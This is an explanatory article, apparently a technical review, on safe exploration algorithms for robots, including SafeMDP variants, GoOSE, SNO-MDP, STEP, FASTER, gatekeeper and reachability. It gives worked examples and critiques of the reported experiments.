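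*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* rejects estimating the constant during exploration where every violation matters, because the robot needs measurements to make the estimate and must already know that it can take them safely. The data would also be biased, because a rover that stays on gentle ground collects readings that change slowly, while the sharpest changes are likely to be at the crater edges it avoids.

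### Learning or relaxing the smoothness assumption

One of several recent approaches to this problem is LoSBO, an algorithm by Fiedler and colleagues that drops the RKHS norm from the safety test and keeps only the Lipschitz constant. It also assumes a hard limit on the sensor's error. The row of cells above works this way if ±3 degrees is the largest error the sensor can make. LoSBO still uses a GP to choose what to measure, but a badly tuned GP can only waste time. Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving the Lipschitz constant from physics or detailed simulation. This is easier for a machine whose designers know how it works than for a crater nobody has visited, and LoSBO would also miss the ledge.

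*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) estimates the RKHS norm from the readings. Its algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the readings to within the sensor's error and calculates the norm of each. It then uses one of the highest norms as its bound, which a neural network can raise for extra caution. As readings accumulate, the random functions resemble the true one more closely and the bound becomes tighter. In a test on 200 artificial functions, the bound was too low for two.

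The algorithm also calculates separate bounds for small regions around each measurement, so a robot that explores only gentle ground doesn't have to move as cautiously as the roughest part of the map would require. In six simulated control tasks, the algorithm improved performance without breaking the safety limit. SafeOpt with too low a bound frequently broke the limit, which in one task meant crashing a lunar lander. With too high a bound, it mostly explored little or stopped early. The new algorithm also safely tuned the controller of a real pendulum over 30 trials.

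The guarantee behind these results is fairly weak. With the researchers' settings, the guaranteed probability of a safe run is about 89% (0.9 × 0.99), and that figure itself holds with 99% confidence. The guarantee also assumes that the true function comes from the same source as the random ones, which the researchers acknowledge they cannot ensure in practice. If the random functions are all smooth, the estimated bound does not allow for a ledge.

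*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) allows for sudden jumps in the unknown function. Engineers write a program that generates possible versions of the function, including versions with jumps if they expect any. The algorithm adjusts each version to fit the readings, then takes the highest and lowest values at each point as the ends of the interval. For terrain, this would mean generating many possible landscapes and certifying only the cells that are safe in all of them.

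By the paper's basic formula, the method needs about 4,700 versions for a map of 100 cells with one safety quantity, given a 5% chance of error at 99% confidence. It would need about 340,000 for the 8,400 cells of SafeMDP's Martian map. The paper also gives a second formula that may produce narrower intervals. The only hardware test so far was again on a pendulum, and the algorithm broke no safety limits in 20 trials.

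This approach comes closest to solving the cliff problem, but its guarantee depends on how well the program's generated landscapes match the real terrain. If ledges are rarer in the generated landscapes than on the real planet, the intervals will be too narrow. If ledges are common in them, almost any unseen cell might contain one, and the robot can certify little ground beyond what its sensors have covered. A robot that may meet cliffs therefore needs a camera or scanner that can detect them from a distance, whichever method it uses to fill the gaps between readings.

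### When safe ground stops being safe

SafeMDP never removes a cell from the safe set. This is reasonable for slope, but near the Moon's south pole, the cell a solar-powered rover came from may now be in shadow. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety*, Wachi, Kajino and Munawar (2018) adapted the algorithm to changing conditions. Their version, ST-SafeMDP, uses a kernel that covers time as well as distance, so older readings count for less. It also has two Lipschitz constants, one for change per unit of distance and one for change per unit of time.

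The return test also has to change, because a path back to the previous safe set is not enough if those cells may be unsafe by the time the rover arrives. The rover needs a next move to a cell that will still be safe then, but the future safe set depends on readings it has not taken. ST-SafeMDP therefore substitutes the set of cells that will stay within the limit even if conditions worsen as fast as the constants allow.

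Suppose the rover needs a brightness of at least 0.40, and brightness can change by at most 0.05 per cell and 0.03 per time step. A cell with a brightness of at least 0.50 now will still have at least 0.44 in two time steps, so it can serve as a refuge. Its neighbour is guaranteed only 0.50 − 0.05 − 0.06 = 0.39, which is below the minimum. The rover chooses its next cell by adding the predicted brightness to three times the width of the interval, which favours cells that are informative and likely to stay lit.

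Wachi and colleagues simulated 15 days of exploration, in 200 time steps, on a one-kilometre square near the lunar south pole divided into cells 10 metres wide. ST-SafeMDP took no unsafe actions, while a version that ignored time took 17. Every cell that ST-SafeMDP labelled safe was safe, but it found only 24% of the safe cells. In 100 simulations on small random maps, ST-SafeMDP never failed, while the version that ignored time failed 36 times.

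The lunar test was easier than exploring the real site would be. The researchers had only five images and filled in the other time steps by linear interpolation, so each cell brightened or darkened steadily for about 50 steps. A real shadow edge can cross a cell much faster. They also fixed β at 2 and excluded cliffs, rocks and hazards that appear suddenly. A mission with good maps could calculate most of the lighting in advance, as Lamarre and colleagues' planner assumes, so learning on site would be more useful for changes that nobody can forecast.

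### A cheaper estimator

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, September 2026) replaced the slow exact GP with a Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which predicts the value at a cell as a weighted average of nearby readings. Readings beyond a set distance, λ, have no weight. The algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, stores a few running totals for each cell. A new reading changes the totals only for cells within λ, so an update takes the same time after 10,000 readings as after ten.

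The confidence interval is also simple to calculate. In the basic case, where all n readings within λ count equally, it extends this far each way:

Lλ + (σ/n) × √(1 + n) × √(2 ln(2N√(1 + n)/δ))

L is the Lipschitz constant, σ describes the size of the sensor's errors and N is the number of cells. The first term covers the difference between a cell and its neighbours, and more readings do not reduce it. The second covers sensor error and shrinks as n grows. The interval holds for all cells and time steps at once with probability 1 − δ, and doesn't need a bound on the RKHS norm.

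Murali and colleagues tested it on a Martian map of 40 by 40 cells with a slope limit of 29 degrees, measuring slope as the tangent of its angle. They used L = 0.08 per cell, λ = 1 cell, σ = 0.04 and δ = 5%. With these values, the interval extends 0.35 each way after one reading, 0.15 after ten and 0.10 after 100. To certify a neighbouring cell, the robot must subtract another 0.08 from the limit of tan 29° = 0.55. After one reading, it can certify the neighbour only if the measured slope is 7 degrees or less. After ten readings, this maximum rises to 18 degrees, and no number of readings can raise it above about 21.5 degrees.

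Unlike the SafeMDP experiment, this one used intervals that were narrow enough to be practical and wide enough for the theorem to apply, if its assumptions hold. The Lipschitz constant is again the doubtful assumption. The researchers used the same value for the Martian map as for their artificial grids, and nothing guarantees that cratered terrain satisfies it. A 5% chance of an unsafe step would also be too high for owners who accept only a 1% chance of losing the robot, unless it would survive most unsafe steps.

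CoLSafe-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds, compared with 10.73 seconds for SNO-MDP, an earlier method based on Gaussian processes. It then spent 35 seconds collecting simulated scientific rewards inside the safe set, compared with 76 seconds for SNO-MDP. It never broke the slope limit, while SNO-MDP broke it once.

The coverage figures are harder to accept. The paper reports 1,979 certified safe states for CoLSafe-MDP and 674 for SNO-MDP. The 40 by 40 grid has only 1,600 cells, and a sixth of them were unsafe, so 1,979 can't be a count of distinct safe cells. SNO-MDP also used a rule that stops the expansion early when the best route appears to lie inside the safe set, so it was not designed to cover as much ground.

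Murali and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs more measurements than a GP does. An extra measurement takes almost no time in a simulation, but a real rover may have to drive to another cell to take it, which uses far more time and energy than the ten seconds of computing the method saves. Their method therefore suits robots that collect many readings as they move, especially on maps where the GP's computing time would grow from seconds to hours.

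## Choosing where to go next under uncertainty

A robot that tried to certify every cell it could safely reach might run out of energy before it did anything useful. Suppose a rover has to cross a square one kilometre wide, divided into cells 10 metres across. The square contains 10,000 cells, while a straight corridor across it, three cells wide, contains 300. If each reading certifies one cell, certifying the whole square takes about 33 times as many readings as certifying the corridor.

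The full map is sometimes worth the effort. A rescue team needs to know about every room in a collapsed building, and a rover that will work in one valley for a year can reuse the certified ground many times. Certifying more ground also gives a robot more ways to retreat. A rover with a single destination needs much less, but if it tests only one corridor and finds it blocked near the far end, it may have to start again.

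### The optimistic and the pessimistic safe set

Many planners keep two versions of the safe set to judge whether more testing is worthwhile. The *pessimistic safe set*, the one used so far, contains the cells that pass every test even if the true values lie at the bad ends of their confidence intervals. The *optimistic safe set* contains every cell that could still pass if future readings turn out well.

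In the earlier crater table, a reading of 18 ± 3 degrees certified ground one metre ahead, so the pessimistic set reaches one metre from that reading. The optimistic set reaches two metres, the distance that would be certified if the true slope were at the lower end of the interval. The software then repeats the calculation from each newly added cell, using that cell's predicted interval. These intervals are wide on unexplored ground, so the optimistic set can spread across a whole plain that the robot has never visited. The optimistic set stops growing where the readings are precise enough to show that the robot could never certify the next cell.

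The gap between the two sets limits how much extra distance caution can add. Suppose the shortest route to a rock is 600 metres through the pessimistic set and 250 metres through the optimistic one. Perfect knowledge of the ground could save the rover at most 350 metres. If it would have to drive 400 metres to take the necessary readings, it should use the long route, unless it expects to make the trip several times. The actual saving may be much smaller, because some of the ground in the gap really is dangerous.

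### GoOSE: testing only what the goal needs

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, used the two sets in an algorithm called GoOSE, short for Goal-Oriented Safe Exploration. SafeMDP, their earlier algorithm, sends the robot to the most uncertain useful cell, wherever the robot is trying to go. GoOSE works as an addition to an ordinary planner that knows nothing about safety:

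1. The planner proposes a target anywhere in the optimistic set.
2. If the target is also in the pessimistic set, the robot goes there.
3. If it isn't, GoOSE ranks the uncertain cells outside the safe set by how much they would help the robot reach the target. It selects the highest-ranked cells that a good reading from inside the safe set could certify immediately.
4. The robot takes that reading at the safe cell with the widest interval, among those that could certify the selected cells. The software then updates both sets.
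5. GoOSE repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has certified the target or the target has dropped out of the optimistic set. In the second case, the planner proposes a new one.

For a rover with a fixed destination, GoOSE scores each cell by adding the length of the safe route from the start to the cell and the length of the shortest possible route from the cell to the goal through the optimistic set. The second distance gets more weight because favouring cells nearer the goal tends to produce a usable path sooner. If that distance counts double, a cell 40 metres from the start and 60 from the goal scores 40 + 120 = 160, while a cell 20 metres from the start and 80 from the goal scores 20 + 160 = 180. GoOSE ranks the first cell higher because its score is lower, even though both routes are 100 metres long.

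GoOSE also updates the safe set faster. When one reading is enough to certify a chain of cells, GoOSE adds the whole chain at once, while SafeMDP adds one cell per cycle. Its safety theorem and assumptions are similar to SafeMDP's. In the worst case, GoOSE has to explore everything that SafeMDP would, but only if the planner's targets require it.

Turchetta and colleagues compared the methods in simulation on height maps from 16 places on Mars. Each map was a square 1 to 1.5 kilometres wide with 10-metre cells, and the researchers chose four pairs of start and goal points on each. They also tested SafeExpOpt-MDP, a 2018 algorithm that heads for reward more directly. The table gives each result as a percentage of SafeMDP's.

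| Measure | GoOSE | SafeExpOpt-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Readings before the first path to the goal | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Cost of the route travelled while exploring | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per cycle | 37.8% | 518% |

GoOSE needed less than a third of SafeMDP's readings. But its exploration route had about 18 times the path cost of SafeExpOpt-MDP's, which would matter a great deal for a rover that uses more energy driving than measuring slopes. Turchetta and colleagues say engineers could easily fix this by giving lower priority to cells far from the robot. SafeExpOpt-MDP, however, may never find a path even when a safe one exists.

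The experiment is weaker evidence about safety. The researchers again replaced the theorem's interval width with a fixed value, which they say "ensures safety in practice", but all three measures in the table are of efficiency. They also tuned the GP for each site with 1,000 readings from random places on the map, which covered between 4% and 10% of its cells. They suggest that satellite images could supply these readings on Mars, but a robot in an unmapped cave would have no such source.

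### SNO-MDP: expanding first, then collecting reward

Some robots try to get as much as possible out of an area, such as the most valuable set of rock measurements, rather than reach a single destination. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) introduces SNO-MDP for this case. It uses one Gaussian process to predict safety and another to predict reward.

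The robot first expands its safe set much as SafeMDP does, then collects reward only inside the certified region. It ranks each cell by the upper end of the cell's reward interval, so it tries cells that might be valuable as well as those it knows are valuable. Separating the two stages simplifies planning, because the robot can ignore uncertainty about safety once the region is fixed. However, it may spend most of its time certifying ground that contains no reward.

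Wachi and Sui therefore added a rule for stopping the expansion early. The software plans as if the whole optimistic set were safe, assigning each certified cell the lowest plausible reward and every other cell the highest. If the best plan still never leaves the certified region, the robot stops expanding, because leaving would not increase its reward even under the most favourable assumptions about the cells outside.

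Suppose a certified cell offers at least 8 points per step, and each later step counts for 90% of the one before. Staying there forever is worth at least 8 / (1 − 0.9) = 80. An uncertified cell might offer 12 points per step, which would be worth 120 once the robot arrives. If the robot must first take five steps that earn nothing, that value falls to 0.9⁵ × 120, or about 71, so the robot stops expanding the certified area. If it needs only three such steps, the value is about 87, so it keeps expanding the area.

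A second version of the rule also uses the probability that each uncertified cell is safe. It stops sooner in practice but does not guarantee that the final plan will be close to the best possible. Neither version lets the robot enter a cell it has not certified, so stopping early affects only the reward.

The second version can be too pessimistic because it applies the doubt about a cell again on every step the robot would spend there. Suppose the cell three steps away has a 95% chance of being safe. Whether it is safe doesn't change over time, so trying to reach it should have a value of about 0.95 × 87, or 83, which is better than 80. The formula gives about 57, so the expansion stops. Moldovan and Abbeel's ramp example involved a related error, in which a planner treated lack of knowledge as fresh randomness on each attempt.

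Wachi and Sui tested SNO-MDP on a Martian height map of 40 by 30 cells, with a slope limit of 25 degrees and an invented reward that varied smoothly across the map. The table gives the total reward as a share of what a robot could have collected if it had known everything from the start.

| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| SNO-MDP with the second early-stopping rule | 0.81 |
| SNO-MDP with the first early-stopping rule | 0.78 |
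| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 0.59 |
| SNO-MDP without early stopping | 0.49 |
| SafeMDP, which ignores reward | 0.34 |

No method took an unsafe action. Without early stopping, SNO-MDP did worse than the older SafeExpOpt-MDP, so most of its advantage came from stopping early. The result comes from one small map, and a different reward could change the ranking. For example, if the best rocks lay beyond a long stretch of uncertain ground, the second rule might stop too soon.

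Later methods address several weaknesses of GoOSE and SNO-MDP. Jiang and colleagues' 2026 method weighs the ground that a reading might open up against the distance the robot must travel to take it. Shinde and colleagues' return test removes the assumption that each command has one certain result, and Murali and colleagues' estimator reduces computing time. But all three methods still assume that the ground varies smoothly, and none has yet guided a real robot across real terrain.

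### STEP: comparing routes when every route has some risk

GoOSE and SNO-MDP divide the ground into cells the robot may enter and cells it may not. In a cave full of rubble, almost every step carries some risk, so the planner also needs to compare degrees of risk. Fan, Otsu and colleagues (2021), in *STEP*, did this with CVaR, the average cost over the worst share of outcomes. Their planner works in five stages:

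1. The software combines recent lidar readings into a height map and estimates the uncertainty of each height.
2. For every cell, it estimates several hazards, including collision, high steps, tipping over and slipping. Each estimate has a mean and a standard deviation.
3. It combines the hazards into a weighted average and calculates the CVaR of the result.
4. A long-range planner searches for the route with the lowest total CVaR, plus a small penalty for distance.
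5. A short-range planner turns the next stretch of the route into a movement that the robot can physically make.

If the combined hazard follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the CVaR of a cell is μ + kσ, where k depends on a risk level, α. In STEP, α is the share of outcomes that the calculation leaves out, so with an α of 0.95 it averages the worst 5%. The earlier energy example uses the reverse convention. The multiplier k is about 0.2 when α is 0.1 and about 2.06 when α is 0.95.

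Changing α can change which route the robot chooses. Suppose a direct route crosses 8 poorly seen cells, each with a mean cost of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. A detour crosses 14 well-seen cells with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.02. When α is 0.1, the direct route costs about 1.1 and the detour 1.5, so the robot takes the direct route. When α is 0.95, the direct route costs 4.1 and the detour 2.0, so it takes the detour.

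Adding up the CVaR of each cell assumes that every cell along the route turns out badly at once. This is right if the whole passage could be muddier than the map suggests. But if the errors in different cells are independent, the true CVaR of the direct route is only about 2.0, so the planner overestimates its risk.

The weighted average can also hide a serious hazard among several mild ones. STEP partly avoids this by marking some cells as impassable regardless of their average, such as those with an obstacle or a step that is too high.

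### What STEP did underground

In 50 simulated runs on random maps, low values of α generally gave shorter paths, while 0.95 led to long detours. Fan and colleagues then used STEP on a wheeled robot, which explored two levels of an abandoned subway measuring about 200 by 100 metres. The subway risk maps show the same trade-off, since raising α closed narrow openings, enlarged obstacles and assigned higher risk to unseen ground. In a lava tube in California, a four-legged robot covered 420 metres in 24 minutes and reached every goal sent by a separate exploration planner.

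A longer paper also titled *STEP* (Dixit, Fan and colleagues, 2023) describes the version the team took to the final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge. This version treats gaps in the lidar readings as possible drops, but only after the robot has seen the area clearly from sufficiently different positions. Without this check, a robot turning into a new room would detect drops wherever the laser had not yet reached. The software also looks for mud and water, which return less laser light.

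The competition course included office corridors 5 feet (about 1.5 metres) wide, a warehouse full of fallen clutter, a cave opening that a person would have to crawl through, and a staircase in a narrow corridor, which was a dangerous drop for wheeled robots. Dixit and colleagues report that the robot planned safe paths through all the sections they show. They provide maps and pictures, but no failure counts or comparison with another planner. The competition shows that STEP could run on a real robot in difficult places, using about one core of the robot's processor, but not how much of the success was due to CVaR.

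Operators can also give each robot its own α, depending on its job. If a robot is trapped and the planner finds no acceptable way out, the software lowers α step by step until an escape route qualifies. This makes sense if staying put would also lose the robot. It is much harder to justify for a rover that is on firm ground and can wait for instructions.

STEP assigns terrain the same risk at every speed and doesn't predict falling debris. It also assumes that uncertainty follows a bell curve. Like STEP, the later systems EVORA and ProTrav penalize uncertainty when planning, but they improve on the bell curve by describing uncertainty in more detail. EVORA learns traction probabilities, and ProTrav considers many possible surfaces.

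### EELS: planning a descent into ice

JPL developed EELS, a snake-like robot, for places that engineers would know even less about in advance. It is intended for Enceladus, an icy moon of Saturn whose vents throw out jets of water vapour and ice. The robot moves by turning screws along its body. Inside a vent, it would push outwards against the ice walls so the jet could not carry it away.

*EELS* (2024) describes combined task and motion planning for a snake robot. A task planner chooses the next action, such as descending or taking another look, and a motion planner works out how to move the body to do it. The two have to work together because a robot bracing itself against a wall can't use the same part of its body to look around a corner. Both also have to account for uncertainty about the ice.

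Field results are still at an early stage. The Planetary Society's *How EELS could change the future of robotic exploration* reports that the team tested a prototype in September 2023 in a natural shaft in Athabasca Glacier in Canada. Once lowered into the shaft, the robot supported its own weight by pressing against opposite walls, then descended 1.5 metres without human control. This shows that it can brace and climb down in real ice, but a single short descent gives little evidence about how well it chooses between routes. The shaft also had no jet pushing upwards.

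### How people do the same thing in stages

People also explore this way without an algorithm. The University of Gothenburg, for example, sent its vehicle Ran under glaciers in stages. The dives began outside the ice, and only the last ones went close enough to measure the layer where the ice meets the water.

In these terms, open water was the seed set and each successful dive enlarged the safe set. An early dive well below the ice can map the underside of the ice with upward-looking sonar, so planners know more before sending the vehicle closer. Operators could not help Ran during a dive, so they made the main decisions about risk between dives, when they could study the data and change the next route.

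Staging makes each step into the unknown smaller but doesn't eliminate the risk. The underwater vehicle Ran completed several dives under Thwaites Glacier in January 2024 before it disappeared on the expedition's last planned dive. Each earlier success showed that the vehicle could handle that route on that day, but was weaker evidence about a new route, where the ice and currents could differ. Anna Wåhlin, who led the project, said afterwards that the team had known the risk and that loss was "a likely end for Ran".

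NASA plans a similar approach for Dragonfly, a nuclear-powered rotorcraft due to launch no earlier than 2028 and explore Saturn's moon Titan. Radio signals take more than an hour to reach Earth from Titan, so nobody can steer the craft around obstacles as it flies. Its designers' early descriptions of the mission include a leapfrog pattern. From site A, the craft flies over site B, which it has already scouted, to examine site C, then turns back and lands at B. People on Earth can study the pictures of C before the craft lands there.

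If the sites are 4 kilometres apart, Dragonfly flies 12 kilometres to advance 4, three times the distance of a direct hop. The extra flying lets it land only at sites it has seen on an earlier flight. The mission team could change this pattern before Dragonfly reaches Titan in the 2030s, especially if the first flights show that its sensors can reliably judge a landing site from the air.

### Sharing the risk between robots

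A team with several robots can send a cheap one ahead as a scout. Suppose a passage has a 10% chance of trapping any robot that enters. If the scout always reveals the trap and the main robot then stays out, the team still has a 10% chance of losing a robot, but it would lose the scout rather than the robot carrying the expensive instruments. The owners therefore need a separate risk budget for each robot. STEP can support this by giving the scout a lower α.

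The scout's success is useful only if the ground would respond to both robots in the same way. A light walking robot might cross a crust that breaks under a heavy rover, so Liu and colleagues' scout measured the strength of the sand as well as walking over it. The scout also has to send back its data before it gets stuck or loses contact. Otherwise, the team may learn only that something went wrong somewhere in the passage.

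More robots also create new hazards. *Multi-Agent Safe Planning with Gaussian Processes* (Zhu, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2020) presents an algorithm for rovers that explore together without communicating. Each rover has to avoid dangerous terrain and predict the others' moves to avoid collisions. The algorithm chooses among actions that pass safety tests for both terrain and collisions. If there are none, it picks the action least likely to cause a collision, even if that action fails the terrain test. This could be a bad choice on a slope, where a slow collision might do less damage than a fall. The method also assumes that every rover can always see where the others are and what they do, which would rarely be true in a cave.

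### Signs of too much caution or boldness

Engineers can check whether the software's confidence intervals are too narrow or too wide by comparing each prediction in the mission log with what the robot measured when it arrived. If the software gave 95% confidence intervals for 200 well-separated cells, about 10 of the true values should fall outside them. If 30 do, the intervals are too narrow and the robot is taking more risk than its owners agreed to. If none do, the intervals are probably too wide, since this would happen less than once in 10,000 missions if the intervals were accurate.

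An overcautious robot repeats readings that no longer change its map, and its safe set stops growing while worthwhile targets remain in the optimistic set. It makes long detours around ground that later proves well within the limits, and it often returns with far more energy than its reserve requires. Logs of this behavior give engineers plenty of data for correcting the settings.

Signs of boldness include tilt or slip that often comes close to the limit, frequent recovery manoeuvres, and ordinary trips that use up part of the energy reserve. Engineers should also review each case where the software relaxed its own risk level to find a route.

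However, a robot can take far too much risk without leaving any of these signs, and a run of safe returns, like Autosub3's, doesn't show that the risk was low. So near misses are more useful than the number of safe returns, and engineers should investigate them even when the robot comes back undamaged.

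## Keeping a fallback manoeuvre ready in flight and under water

The planners described so far let a robot wait in a certified cell while its software chooses the next one. But a fast drone travels several metres before it can stop, and an AUV in a current keeps drifting after its propeller stops. Both need a *fallback manoeuvre*, a prepared action such as braking or turning away that keeps them safe if the plan fails.

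### How sight limits speed

A drone has to be able to stop before it reaches the edge of what it can see, because an obstacle may lie just beyond. If it can see d metres ahead, takes t seconds to react and brakes at a metres per second squared, its speed v must satisfy:

v × t + v² / (2a) ≤ d, which gives v ≤ √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

A robot that can see 10 metres ahead and brakes at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds has a top safe speed of √101 − 1, or about 9 m/s. If it can see only 5 metres ahead, its top safe speed is about 6 m/s. Halving the distance lowers the speed by only a third because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

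The delay includes the time needed to take the measurement, update the map, plan and tilt the drone, since a multi-rotor has to tilt before it can brake. If this takes 0.5 seconds, the top safe speed for a drone that can see 10 metres ahead falls to 7.8 m/s.

The sight distance is the distance along the path to the first unobserved spot, which may be much shorter than the sensor's range. With a lidar that reaches 70 metres, the same drone could cross an open field at 25 m/s. Five metres from a blind corner, it would again be limited to 6 m/s.

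### FASTER: a second path inside observed space

The simplest way to respect this limit is to plan only through observed space and end every plan with a stop. But the drone then has to slow down early for a stop that it usually won't need. Tordesillas, Lopez and colleagues (2020), in *FASTER*, avoid this by planning two paths at every update:

1. Plan a fast path towards the goal, treating unobserved space as free.
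2. Find the point where this path first enters unobserved space.
3. Go back along the path to the last point from which the drone could still brake in time. At 6 m/s, with braking at 5 m/s², this is 3.6 metres earlier.
4. From that point, plan a second path that comes to a stop entirely inside observed free space.
5. Commit to the first part of the fast path followed by the second path, then repeat with the newest map.

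If the software can't find a new pair of paths in time, the drone follows the committed path to its end and stops there. Usually the software finds a new pair before the drone has to brake. The safety proof assumes that nothing in the surroundings moves and that the map has no errors.

In simulated flights round a corner with an obstacle behind it, FASTER avoided a crash in all five runs at each speed limit of 4, 6 and 8 m/s. Without its fallback path, the drone still didn't crash at 4 m/s, but it crashed in three of five runs at 6 m/s and in all five at 8 m/s. In another corner test, FASTER reached 6.0 m/s, while a planner restricted to observed space reached 5.1 m/s.

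Real drones running FASTER reached 7.8 m/s. The onboard computer finished each of the two path calculations in less than 32 milliseconds at least three-quarters of the time. However, an external motion-capture system measured the drones' positions, whereas a drone in a cave has to estimate its own. NASA lost its Mars helicopter Ingenuity after such an estimate failed in flight.

*SUPER*, a drone about 35 centimetres wide, uses the same idea with a better sensor. HKU Bulletin's *With Flying Colours* explains that the drone plans a fast path and a backup path every tenth of a second, using a lidar that detects obstacles up to 70 metres away. *Safety-assured high-speed navigation for MAVs* (2025) reports real flights at more than 20 m/s and a failure rate 35.9 times lower than that of the methods SUPER was compared with.

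Tests by rival teams in 2026 were less favourable. In the cluttered forest used in *LOONG* (2026), SUPER succeeded in all ten runs with a speed limit of 8 m/s but in only four of ten with a limit of 25 m/s. The higher limit raised its average speed only from 6.8 to 7.3 m/s, which would save less than a second per flight. Even ten successes in ten runs are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

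In *FLAP* (2026), SUPER completed less than 80% of the path through a winding corridor in every trial. According to the paper, this was probably because much of the route lay outside the sensor's view during fast stretches, so the software could not find a backup path. A drone has to tilt by about 27 degrees to accelerate at 5 m/s², and a fixed sensor tilts with it. The distance in the speed formula therefore depends on where the sensor is pointing as well as on its range.

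### gatekeeper: accepting a plan only if a backup follows it

Agrawal, Chen and Panagou (2022), in *gatekeeper*, designed a check that engineers can add to an existing planner. The engineers supply a *backup controller*, such as "brake and hover", and a *backup set*, which contains states where that controller keeps the vehicle safe indefinitely. At each update, the software does the following:

1. It takes the planner's newest path.
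2. It simulates the vehicle following this path for a time T and then switching to the backup controller.
3. It accepts the result if the simulated vehicle stays in space known to be safe and ends in the backup set.
4. It tries about ten values of T, longest first, and commits to the first that passes.
5. If none passes, the vehicle continues on its last committed path, including the backup at the end.

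The first committed path ends in a backup set, and the software replaces it only with another path that does too, so a check that covers only a few seconds can protect the vehicle indefinitely. The proof assumes that the sensors never mark unsafe space as safe, that the vehicle starts with a valid path, and that disturbances such as wind have a known limit.

The backup can keep the vehicle moving instead of stopping it. In the main simulation, a helicopter follows the edge of a spreading wildfire, where hovering would let the fire catch up. Its backup controller flies directly away from the fire, faster than the fire can spread. With gatekeeper, the helicopter stayed at least 49 metres from the fire and averaged 14.9 m/s, against a target of 15. The median check took 3.4 milliseconds. With the planner alone, the helicopter entered the fire three times. With FASTER, it stayed safe but averaged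 12.6 m/s and got trapped in a pocket of the fire's edge. Agrawal and colleagues later tested gatekeeper on a real quadrotor among obstacles that it sensed in flight.

The choice of T matters a good deal. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compared gatekeeper with model predictive shielding, an older method that checks only whether the backup would work after the next update. In their simulation, an obstacle as wide as the corridor sweeps through at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed, but the robot can hide in a side pocket. The older method kept sending the robot back to the pocket, and the robot never reached its goal. With gatekeeper, the robot hid once and then reached the goal, because the software could accept a plan whose backup became available only later. Searching the values of T took about 11 milliseconds, or 1.3 when the computer tested them all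 in parallel.

Kim and colleagues also point out that a poor backup controller or an inaccurate model weakens all such methods. For example, if the backup turns the vehicle too slowly, the software rejects paths that a better backup would have made safe.

Recent work has applied gatekeeper to exploration. In *Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints* (2025), a simulated drone always kept a way back within a fixed budget. It turned back when the route ahead failed the check, then got farther on the next attempt because it had mapped more space. When the budget was too small to reach the goal, the drone stayed safe but repeated the same trip without making progress. In the hardware tests in *Provably Safe Stein Variational Clarity-Aware Informative Planning* (2025), each planning step took about 100 milliseconds. Those tests used 17 motion-capture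 cameras to track the robot in an indoor arena, so they don't show how well the method handles position errors.

### Reachability: working backwards from the collision

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability calculates every state from which the vehicle can still avoid a collision. A state here includes speed as well as position. The calculation works as follows:

1. Mark every state that counts as a collision.
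2. Step back a fraction of a second, and mark every state from which the worst disturbance would carry the vehicle into a marked state whatever its controls did.
3. Repeat until there are no more states to mark. The vehicle can escape from every unmarked state, and the calculation also gives the best escape action.
4. In flight, let any planner control the vehicle until it comes close to a marked state, then apply the escape action.

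Suppose a drone can brake at 5 m/s² and a gust can push it towards a wall at up to 1 m/s², which leaves at least 4 m/s² for braking. At 8 m/s, the drone may need up to 8 metres to stop, so the calculation marks every position closer to the wall than that as unsafe. Without the gust, the distance would be 6.4 metres.

The computation this method needs grows quickly with the number of quantities in the model. With 100 values for each quantity, a model with two position and two speed quantities has 100 million states, and a model with three of each has a trillion. Engineers therefore often simplify the vehicle. Fisac and Akametalu (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, treated a quadrotor as a point mass. The real quadrotor then learned to fly by trial and error, using reinforcement learning, and never crashed, because the safety software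 took over when necessary.

In an unknown place, every new image changes the known obstacles and therefore the set of marked states. *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2019) introduced a way to update the set in real time and reported tests of it on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. The method assumes that nothing else moves, that the robot knows its exact position and that its sensors are perfect within their range.

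gatekeeper avoids most of this calculation. As *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) explains, engineers could in principle compute all the states that have a safe continuation, but gatekeeper needs only a smaller set that they already know. The cost is that it sometimes rejects a state from which a full reachability calculation would have found an escape.

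### Predictive control: ending every plan in a safe set

Model predictive control plans a short series of actions, carries out the first and then plans again. A plan that is safe for three seconds can still leave the vehicle too close to a wall to stop in the fourth. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, therefore require every plan to end in a *terminal set*, where a known controller can keep the vehicle safe. Their method also learns how the vehicle responds to commands:

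1. Fit a GP to the vehicle's past responses.
2. For each step of a possible plan, predict the range of states the vehicle might be in.
3. Reject the plan if any range crosses a safety limit or if the last one extends outside the terminal set.
4. Carry out the first action, record the response and plan again.

If the software finds no new plan, the vehicle can finish the old one and switch to the known controller.

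Koller and colleagues do not assume that prediction errors at different steps are independent. If each of 25 steps has a typical error of 10 centimetres, independent errors would add up to about 50 centimetres, because many would cancel out. But if the model always underestimates the vehicle's drift, the errors would add up to 2.5 metres.

The ranges must stay small enough to fit inside the terminal set, so an uncertain model allows only short or cautious plans. Agrawal and colleagues add that avoiding obstacles makes the optimisation *non-convex*, so a solver may settle on a poor solution or find none even when one exists.

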